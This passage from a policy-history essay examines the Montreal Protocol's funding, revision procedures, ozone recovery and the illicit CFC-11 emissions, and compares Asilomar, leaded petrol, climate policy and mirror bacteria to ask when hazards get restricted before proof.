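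Trade pressure alone would have been harsh on countries that had contributed little to the problem. Article 5 allowed a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year to delay each limit by ten years, provided it stayed below that figure. China had about 1.1 billion people and India about 800 million, so at 0.3 kilograms each they could together have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, over two-thirds of world production in 1978. If their use had grown to that level, inside the treaty or outside it, it could have cancelled much of the industrial countries' cuts.

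China and India did not sign in 1987. The original treaty required parties to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes for developing countries, but committed no money. At London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory that stops using CFCs. These countries promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

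Industrial and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the Fund. Most of its projects go through UNEP, two other United Nations agencies and the World Bank, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. The Fund gave developing countries a bargaining position, because the London changes acknowledged that these countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received.

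The parties still argue about the amount. Before they met in Kigali in November 2026, their technical panel estimated that the Fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. They agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, calls this adequate, but the sum is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need. Some projects will presumably have to wait unless they cost less than the panel expected.

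### Changing the limits as evidence came in

Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they convene expert panels, which have up to a year to report. The panels cover technology and economics as well as atmospheric science and the effects of ultraviolet radiation. The parties can therefore tighten a limit either because the damage looks worse or because industry has found a cheap way to do without a chemical.

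The system still runs on this schedule. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes the latest round, which involves hundreds of scientists. They had their second drafts ready in January 2026, sent them to outside reviewers in April and met in Geneva in July to go over the summary. The full report is due on 31 December.

An adjustment is one of two ways the parties can respond to new evidence. It makes deeper or faster cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. The parties must first try to reach consensus, but if they cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough. Under the 1987 rules, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after official notice goes out, and governments do not have to ratify it. Countries rarely agree to let others tighten their obligations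 by vote. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, though a government that objects knows it could lose a vote.

To control a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Amendments are also slower than adjustments. The adjustments agreed at London in June 1990 took effect in March 1991, but the London amendment needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992. Requiring ratification for new chemicals seems sensible, because a government that joined in 1987 had accepted only that it would eventually have to give up CFCs, not any chemical the other parties might later add.

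The parties used both procedures at London and again at Copenhagen in November 1992. By the London meeting they had the Ozone Trends Panel's findings and the first reports under Article 6. A further assessment in 1991 found ozone loss outside the polar regions in winter and also in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. The table gives the limits for industrial countries.

| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
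|---|---|---|---|
| Original five CFCs | 50 per cent cut from 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000, except essential uses | End by 1994, except essential uses |
| Carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and raw material for CFCs | None | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | None | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
| HCFCs, weaker ozone depleters that replaced CFCs | None | Reporting only | End by 2030 |
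| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | None | None | Freeze from 1995 |

Under the 1987 schedule, the country in the example could still have used 5,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1999. After Copenhagen, it had to cut its use to 2,500 tonnes in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from any agreed essential uses. The original cut would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine, so the treaty protected the ozone layer mainly because governments could replace its first limits quickly.

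At London the parties also changed the voting rule for adjustments. The old rule took account of each country's consumption, which gave the largest users of CFCs the most power. The new rule ignored consumption and required a two-thirds majority of all parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Developing countries, which were about to take on binding limits, thus gained a say in how fast those limits could tighten.

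The parties later extended the treaty to chemicals that do not deplete ozone. Industry had replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs, which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed at Kigali to reduce them. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

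### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Every country has now ratified the treaty, and by the Ozone Secretariat's count the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds much more slowly because CFCs last for decades. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the last full assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments kept their policies in place.

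The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, although chlorine had not surged in between. NOAA (2026) attributes the change to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept a large area of air cold enough for ozone-destroying clouds.

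A better test is to compare the hole with the one the same weather would have produced when levels of ozone-depleting substances were higher. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if those substances had still been at their 2000 peak. The comparison relies on a model, but it separates the effect of the treaty from that of a bad winter. Newman also sees the hole's later appearance in recent years as a sign of healing, although WMO found that ozone loss set in relatively early in 2025.

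Recovery could still take longer than the 2022 assessment expected. The treaty limits do not cover feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other products. In London, governments wrote this exclusion into the definition of production, assuming that little feedstock would escape. The 2022 assessment found that more was escaping than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research in which growing feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

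### The missing CFC-11

Parties report their own production and trade, so a government that does not know about an illegal factory will leave it out. Measurements of the atmosphere provide an independent check. CFC-11 has no natural source and lasts about half a century, long enough for winds to spread it around the world. If scientists know how much is in the air and how fast it breaks down, they can calculate how much people are releasing.

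All countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking CFC-11, and a change in atmospheric circulation could have slowed its decline at the surface, but neither seemed able to explain an increase this large. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia. The group concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

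Two separate investigations found sources of CFC-11 in China. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers there had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues then analysed measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from the Chinese mainland. The researchers used weather models to trace the air backwards, and in 2019 they reported that eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes more a year than before 2013, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

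The Chinese government inspected foam makers and chemical plants, shut down illegal production and set up more monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase, and emissions from eastern China also fell. The timing makes it likely that enforcement ended most of the illegal production. Some of the illegally produced gas remains in insulating foam and will leak out over the coming decades.

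Nobody reported the violation for about six years, but most of it was stopped little more than a year after that. Because two stations happened to lie downwind, the scientists could attribute at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. They had too few stations near other industrial regions to locate the rest. In September 2026, WMO warned that the capacity to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

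Scientists today see a similar discrepancy with HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that the treaty controls. They find more of it in the air than countries' reports account for. At Kigali in November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them.

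## Whether the restrictions were precaution, cost-benefit judgment or self-interest

Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol look like counterexamples to the view that institutions adopt a safety measure only once they understand the hazard. The argument runs:

1. When people adopted the restriction, nobody had proved the harm.
2. The restriction was costly to the people who adopted it.
3. They adopted it because of the possible harm.
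4. Therefore they acted ahead of knowledge of the hazard.

A restriction adopted before harm was proven is poor evidence of caution if it required no sacrifice or if people adopted it for an unrelated reason.

It is fairly clear that nobody had proved the harm in either case. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace (2015) found that biologists at the time often called the risks speculative and seem to have thought them very unlikely and hard to estimate. They could still argue for caution, since a small chance of a very large harm can justify it.

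The Montreal negotiators knew more than that, since chemists had measured the reactions by which chlorine destroys ozone. They therefore agreed to the treaty before there was proof, but with some evidence. The American aerosol ban of 1978 is a purer case of precaution. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that in 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since. They could regret the ban for that reason only because the government had imposed it without proof.

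### What the restrictions cost

The biologists mainly sacrificed time. The moratorium delayed promising experiments for about seven months, in a field where a few weeks could decide who published first. According to Grace, the biologists who proposed it limited the list of deferred experiments partly so that other scientists would accept it. She points out that stopping the whole field would have been a vast sacrifice, so their willingness to accept a short, narrow pause is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted a long one.

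American officials expected the cost of the ozone treaty to be tiny beside the benefits, which makes the cost harder to judge. In May 1987 President Reagan's Domestic Policy Council met to review the American negotiating position. Thomas Moore, of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, had drafted a paragraph of *Ozone Background Paper* (1987) for the meeting. He calculated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued this benefit at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. He estimated that a further cut of 30 per cent would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, but with a much lower ratio of benefits to costs.

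Officials' talking points for the meeting are in the Reagan Library's folder *Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). They begin with the government's "ultimate objective" of "an environmental policy in which the benefits outweigh the costs" and do not mention precaution.

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) explains how the agency estimated such large benefits. Analysts first assumed that without controls the use of CFCs and halons would grow until 2050. They used an atmospheric model to estimate the resulting loss of ozone, which reached 50 per cent or more by 2100. They then estimated how much extra ultraviolet radiation would result, and that it would cause about 178 million additional skin cancers and 3.7 million deaths among Americans born before 2075. Finally, they multiplied the number of deaths they expected each policy to prevent by a standard value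 for a human life.

Preventing cancer accounted for almost all of the benefit, between $1.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion depending on how strict the controls were. Protecting crops was worth at most $27.7 billion.

### Whether the United States acted on cost-benefit grounds

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the treaty because its officials believed that Americans would gain far more than they paid. He relies on these EPA estimates, in 1985 dollars:

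| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7 per cent | 10.4 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50 per cent | 49 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| Benefits to Americans | | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to Americans | | $21 billion | $21 billion |

If the figures are right, the United States would have gained by making the cuts even if no other country did, although acting alone would mostly have postponed the damage. Sunstein therefore argues that the treaty was not a great act of self-sacrifice. He does not vouch for the figures, since his explanation requires only that officials believed them. He also notes that the calculation was generous in one respect, because the analysts discounted future benefits at a low rate and so gave considerable weight to Americans not yet born.

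His best evidence that the analysis influenced the decision comes from Benedick, who recalled the economists' study as "a major break" in the dispute between the White House budget office, which was sceptical of strong controls, and EPA, which favoured them. But the dates suggest that the study did more to defend the American position than to create it. The State Department had set its objectives, a freeze followed by cuts that might reach 95 per cent, in November 1986, six months before Moore wrote his paragraph. On the day of the May meeting, Alan Hill, the chairman of the White House environmental council, warned colleagues that it was "quite late for a reversal".

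The officials also had a legal reason to want a treaty. An environmental group had sued EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to issue a proposal by 1 December 1987 on whether to regulate CFCs further at home. Papers in the Reagan Library describe the Clean Air Act's threshold for action as low, and list sparing domestic industry the disadvantage of being regulated alone as an important American aim. That aim was self-interested, but it arose from a precautionary law passed in 1977, in which Congress authorised EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health.

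Even if cost-benefit analysis did settle the matter, its estimates of the benefits depended on an unconfirmed theory. Moore made his calculation "given the current model projections", and the estimate that the treaty would save nearly one million lives assumed that the models were right. EPA left the Ozone Trends Panel's findings out of its final analysis, although the panel had reported five months earlier. The figures also depended on a forecast of industrial growth. EPA predicted a 50 per cent loss of ozone, against the National Academy of Sciences' 1984 estimate of 2 to 4 per cent, largely because EPA expected emissions to keep rising for decades.

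The officials could have been badly wrong about all this and still have had a good case. Suppose the freeze and first cut would bring the $1,328 billion in benefits that Moore estimated if the theory was right, and none if it was wrong. At a cost of $13 billion, they were worthwhile if the theory had even a 1 per cent chance of being right.

The costs were uncertain too, and officials acknowledged in their talking points that nobody could estimate them precisely in advance. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, later put the cost of phasing CFCs out completely at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years, for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. A complete phase-out was much stricter than the policy the Council was considering. But even if the freeze and first cut had cost $99.4 billion, Moore's figure for the benefits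 would still have been thirteen times as large.

Cost-benefit analysis and precaution overlap. The weak precautionary principle is only that uncertainty should not delay cost-effective measures, and judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires putting a value on a harm that may never happen. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the Food and Drug Administration when it proposed its aerosol ban in 1976, called it "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Morris quotes this as an example of precaution, but it is also a cost-benefit argument. Russell Peterson, a White House environmental adviser who had worked at DuPont for 26 years, went further. He said that chemicals "are not innocent until proven guilty", which puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

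Sunstein's account does weaken the counterexample in one way. Governments that expected a trillion dollars of benefit for a few billion showed only that they will count an unproven harm when the price is low, not that they would accept a restriction whose cost was close to its expected benefit.

### DuPont and the substitutes

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of the American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It opposed regulation at first, but promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont later changed its position largely to pursue its own economic interests.

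The American move away from CFC aerosols had left DuPont with more factories than it needed. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for over a decade, and the two most common CFCs earned little. The company had started looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. By its account (1986), it published findings in 1980 that several chemicals were environmentally safe and suitable for some existing uses. It then stopped funding the work. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that customers would not buy a more expensive substitute while they could still get CFCs. In *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, Greenpeace says the company stopped because it knew Reagan's election had removed the political pressure. These explanations overlap, since without political pressure nobody had a reason to pay more for a substitute.

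DuPont resumed work on CFC substitutes in 1986. That June two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran ozone models with the latest production figures and found that continued growth in CFCs would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September the company announced support for an international limit. Steed also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

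Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont stood to gain from restrictions on CFCs, because it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price and few rivals had the chemical engineering to make them. Most customers could absorb the increase, since the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator, but they would pay it only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. According to Sunstein, the economist Scott Barrett found that DuPont had warned that production would move to countries outside a treaty unless its membership was wide. The Protocol's trade restrictions addressed this concern.

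Until the treaty was signed, DuPont said that the science justified a limit on CFCs but not an immediate reduction. Within a week of the Ozone Trends Panel's report in March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. An executive later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week. This may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the managers had already made the commercial decision in 1986. They also report that the vice-president for external affairs urged his colleagues to act before another producer took the credit.

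Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that technology made the Montreal Protocol possible. It points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a, the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It also argues that public pressure was weak. In an American poll taken a few months after the treaty was signed, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

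But those dates also suggest that technology alone was not enough to change DuPont's position. DuPont had a patented process for six years before it supported any limit, and it still did not have a full set of substitutes ready when it decided to give up CFCs. Company officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, that alternatives for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away.

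The Montreal Protocol did not work out as DuPont would have wished if it had written the rules itself. Some of the best substitutes came from its customers. Once electronics firms could see that CFC-113 was going to disappear, many switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make circuit boards that needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont's replacement. The company lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the replacements DuPont had hoped to sell.

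The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Without regulation there could be no substitutes, but many people thought that without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation. That promise seems important, because before 1987 DuPont had candidate chemicals and some idea of their price, which was enough to make a limit look feasible. The heavy investment came when regulation was likely or already in force. In his history of the treaty, as Sunstein reports it, Edward Parson links the industry's change of position in 1986 to progress on substitutes, but gives most of the credit for the 50 per cent cut to American officials who held to an extreme demand through months of opposition.

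Commercial interest helps explain how far each government was willing to go. Britain's CFC exports were valuable, and its government listened closely to the manufacturer Imperial Chemical Industries. The European Community, whose own producers opposed deep cuts, wanted only a freeze. The restriction itself is harder to explain by commercial interest alone. DuPont could profit from replacing CFCs only because other people feared what CFCs might do, and it had no reason to invent that fear, which had already taken away much of its aerosol market.

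### Motives at Asilomar

The biologists also had private reasons for caution, though they had no substitute to sell. On the last evening of the conference, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described what might happen to scientists and universities if recombinant DNA hurt people and they sued. According to Grace, the talk frightened many of the participants and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. She also finds that many were anxious to avoid regulation by outsiders and hoped to make it unnecessary by setting their own limits.

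These motives probably affected what the conference decided. One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own. Sheldon Krimsky, the historian of the controversy, suspects the organisers feared that public disagreement would invite others to take control.

The participants also had a private reason to oppose restrictions, because they wanted to get back to their experiments. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own work safe and other people's risky. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call had started the dispute, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake. Self-interest may therefore explain the conference's decision to end the moratorium at least as well as it explains the scientists' acceptance of rules.

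The order of events also limits how much the fear of lawsuits and legislation can explain. Berg put off his experiment in 1971, after colleagues objected and before any legislature had taken an interest. Dworkin spoke seven months after the moratorium began. Scientists also had reason to fear a lawsuit over an escaped bacterium only if it might hurt somebody. Liability gave them a personal stake in a danger that would otherwise have fallen mainly on other people. Their fear of lawsuits is therefore compatible with the claim that they acted because of the possible harm, though they did not act purely for the public's sake.

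### Too late for the ozone hole

Another objection is that governments acted before they had proof, but still too late. Mégie, with Minh Ha-Duong and Didier Hauglustaine, argues that precaution only partly succeeded because the measures did not come soon enough to prevent the ozone hole.

When Molina and Rowland published their warning, the stratosphere could take little more chlorine before an ozone hole appeared. Benedick puts the concentration in the early 1970s at about two parts per billion, roughly the level above which the hole formed. Mégie calculated that cuts beginning in 1978 would have been just enough, which implies slightly more room.

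The Montreal Protocol is still a counterexample, whether or not it succeeded, because governments signed it before they had proof. But they signed it thirteen years after Molina and Rowland published the theory, which was too late to prevent the ozone hole.

### When it pays to wait

Whether a government should act before it has proof depends partly on how much harm builds up while it waits. A small model with invented numbers shows how.

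Let *p* be the probability that the theory of harm is right, *L* the loss a restriction would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the restriction. Acting now is better than never acting if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose a restriction costs $20 billion and the theory has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each year's emissions do $0.1 billion of damage for every year they remain in the air. If the gas lasts ten years, each year's emissions do $1 billion of damage, and a century's do $100 billion. The expected loss is 30 per cent of that, or $30 billion, which is more than the $20 billion cost, so restricting the gas now is better than never restricting it.

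But the government could also wait for research to settle the question. If the theory is wrong, the government saves the whole $20 billion. If the theory is right, the government pays the $20 billion later and also suffers the extra damage, *D*, from the emissions in between. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p* × (*C* + *D*), and waiting is cheaper if this is less than *C*. With these numbers, *D* must be below about $47 billion.

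CFCs last much longer than ten years, and the main ones typically last 50 to 100. The table compares the short-lived gas with one that lasts 75 years, the middle of that range. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Gas lasting 10 years | Gas lasting 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one year's emissions, if the theory is right | 1 | 7.5 |
| Expected cost of never restricting | 30 | 225 |
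| Cost of restricting now | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of waiting 5 years | 7.5 | 17.25 |
| Expected cost of waiting 10 years | 9 | 28.5 |

For the short-lived gas, waiting for the answer is much better than restricting now, though restricting now is better than never restricting it. For the long-lived gas, waiting is better only if the answer arrives within about six years. If it takes longer, the expected damage from the delay is greater than the expected saving.

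A government can also restrict part of the activity while it waits. Suppose half the emissions come from uses that people can give up at a cost of $3 billion, as many did with aerosols. If the government makes that cut at once and waits ten years before deciding on the rest, the expected cost is about $19.4 billion. This is much lower than the expected cost of waiting without any cut, and slightly lower than that of imposing the full restriction immediately.

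The model assumes that research will settle the question by a known date, and the case for waiting to restrict CFCs was weakest on this point. The forecasts shifted so much that a government that had waited from 1974 to 1984 would have been about as unsure as when it started, with ten more years of CFCs in the air. The model also assumes that damage grows steadily with emissions, but Antarctic ozone collapsed once chlorine passed a certain level, so the last few years of delay did far more harm than the earlier ones.

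By September 1987 the case for waiting a little longer had become stronger, because aircraft were already sampling the ozone hole and six more months of emissions would have added little to the total. The negotiators in effect got the benefit of waiting anyway, since the first limit took effect nearly two years later and the largest cut was to come only after further scientific reviews.

Biologists working on recombinant DNA stopped the experiments they feared most while they looked for safeguards, whereas governments that waited for evidence about CFCs let the emissions continue. The biologists gave up little by pausing, and the harm they guarded against might have had no natural end, because bacteria copy themselves. If an escape would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, the pause is worthwhile when it has more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing an escape.

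That calculation counts only the harm that a restriction prevents. Grace imagines laboratories from which an organism escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve the rate. The rules halve the problem if the organism gives people a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

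## The conditions that let restriction run ahead of knowledge

Plenty of hazards look worth restricting on paper, and governments still leave them alone until people are visibly ill. Something besides the arithmetic must have helped at Asilomar and Montreal. An enabling condition is a feature of a case that makes restriction before settled knowledge more likely, and the two cases suggest six candidates:

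1. A credible mechanism: specialists can describe how the harm would happen, and their colleagues take the description seriously.
2. A countable target: people can name what they want to restrict and tell how much of it is going on.
3. Affordable restraint: those who must hold back can bear the cost, or soon will be able to.
4. Few actors: a small number of people, firms or governments can make the restriction work by agreeing to it.
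5. A lever over holdouts: somebody can make refusal expensive.
6. A revisable rule: the limit can loosen or tighten as evidence comes in.

The ozone negotiators had stronger evidence than the biologists for their account of how harm could occur. Chemists had confirmed the main ozone reactions in the laboratory, but nobody had tested the steps in the biologists' account when the moratorium began. Both accounts worried experts in the relevant field, which may be all this condition requires, since few legislators could have checked either one.

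CFCs were also much easier to monitor than recombinant DNA experiments, because a few companies made the chemicals and customs officers could record shipments at borders. The biologists could name the experiments they wanted to stop, but nobody could tell from outside what a laboratory was doing, and NIH depended on scientists to report it.

In both cases, the first restrictions required little sacrifice. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and weakened bacteria then allowed scientists to resume most of the work. Governments first restricted CFCs in spray cans, and by the time they turned to refrigerators, the industry had substitutes it hoped to sell.

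Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol each involved few actors. The eleven people who signed the 1974 letter included the two who had first spliced plasmids in this way, and DuPont alone owned nearly a quarter of the world's capacity for making CFCs. NIH could enforce restrictions by withholding grants, though it had no power over private companies, and parties to the Protocol could refuse to trade with countries outside it.

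NIH loosened its rule and the ozone treaty's parties tightened theirs, but both groups had left themselves room to do the opposite. This probably made agreement easier, because a sceptic could accept the rule expecting it to be relaxed, while a worried colleague could accept it expecting it to be tightened. NIH is still revising its recombinant DNA guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would tighten the rules by covering all biohazards and loosen them by removing "red tape" for low-risk research.

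### What two successes cannot show

Asilomar and Montreal were chosen as cases because restriction happened, so any feature they share looks like a cause. In both cases, for instance, a scientist who raised the alarm later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Berg in 1980, Molina and Rowland in 1995). Nobody thinks a future prize helped bring about the restriction, but it meets the same test as the six conditions, which is that it appears in both cases.

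Features that most scientific alarms share are especially easy to mistake for causes of restriction. Suppose nine in ten alarms come with a credible mechanism, and that having one makes no difference to what governments do. Two restricted cases picked at random would still both have a mechanism 81 per cent of the time.

Cases that turned out differently are more informative. They show that a condition is not sufficient if a hazard met it and nobody restricted the hazard, and that it is not necessary if people restricted a hazard that didn't meet it. But six conditions, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The three contrasts below can rule out some simple explanations, but they cannot prove the others.

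### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, a fault that wastes fuel and can damage the engine. Garages began selling the treated petrol in 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive, and DuPont manufactured it. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and more than thirty others fell ill. New York City and several other places stopped sales of the treated petrol.

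Everyone accepted that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it, but they disagreed about whether exhaust from leaded gasoline was dangerous. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, warned that cars would spread lead through city streets. Henderson predicted that the damage would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

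The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales of leaded gasoline in May 1925, when the Surgeon General held a conference on its safety. He then appointed a committee of experts, who examined 252 men, mainly drivers and garage workers in Ohio. Some showed signs of having absorbed lead, but the committee found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use over a longer period might prove harmful, and urged the government to keep investigating. Congress did not pay for that research, and sales resumed within months. For about four decades, industry-funded scientists produced most of the studies.

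Leaded petrol therefore had a longer moratorium than recombinant DNA did, but no enforceable controls followed it. A biologist who wanted to resume work in 1976 had to satisfy NIH, which controlled the funding. The Public Health Service had no power to forbid a fuel, so once its committee declined to recommend a ban, the company could start selling again. The committee had also studied whether exposed men were already ill, which it could answer in a few months, while Henderson feared harm that would take much longer to appear.

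By the other conditions, leaded gasoline should have been easy to restrict. The target was a single compound, a handful of companies controlled it, and the harm came from lead, which doctors had known to be poisonous since antiquity. Motorists could probably have afforded to go without it too, since engineers knew that alcohol also prevented knock, although far more of it was needed. But the companies had a reason to prefer lead, because General Motors had patented its use and nobody could patent alcohol. DuPont was a seller in both 1925 and 1987, so corporate character is unlikely to explain the different outcomes. In 1987 DuPont could hope to sell the substitute itself, whereas in 1925 any distiller could have made alcohol.

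The government and the industry settled on a voluntary ceiling of three cubic centimetres of the lead additive per gallon. In 1959, the Public Health Service raised the ceiling to four. The United States began to phase lead out of petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

### Greenhouse gases

The science of global warming was in some ways firmer than the science of ozone. The National Academy of Sciences heavily revised its ozone forecasts within a few years. But in 1979 one of its panels estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and that range stood almost unchanged for four decades.

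Governments even adopted the weak precautionary principle for the climate. The 1992 climate convention repeats the Rio Declaration's rule about scientific certainty nearly word for word. At Kyoto in 1997, industrial countries agreed to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average, but the United States never ratified the agreement. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The world now emits over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

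EPA expected the ozone treaty to bring Americans benefits worth about 170 times its cost, whereas Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would cost them $325 billion and bring them $12 billion in benefits. Such figures leave out a good deal, but a government that believed the Kyoto estimate had no selfish reason to join. Carbon dioxide is also emitted on a much larger scale, about 37 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels, which is over 40,000 times the weight of CFCs the world produced in 1978. The sources include nearly every power station, vehicle and steelworks.

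Neither public alarm nor a lack of warning seems to account for the difference. Dialogue Earth judged in 2012 that Americans in the late 1980s were no more worried about ozone than they had been about the climate over the previous ten years. At a meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Adam Day of the United Nations University said, "The problem isn't anticipation — it's policy lag." Day thinks regulators tend to take a technology seriously only after markets depend on it.

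The best comparison is between two greenhouse gases, HFCs and carbon dioxide. Both warm the planet, but HFCs come from a small industry that can make replacements, and the ozone treaty already had trade rules and a fund when its parties agreed to reduce HFCs in 2016. Because scientists understood the warming well by then, this is evidence about what makes restriction possible in general, and only indirectly about restriction ahead of knowledge.

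### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, so people would have to build it.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The 38 signatories included people who had wanted to make one. Kate Adamala, for example, had worked towards mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke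 antibodies. The viruses that attack bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. It would not necessarily starve either, because *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species.

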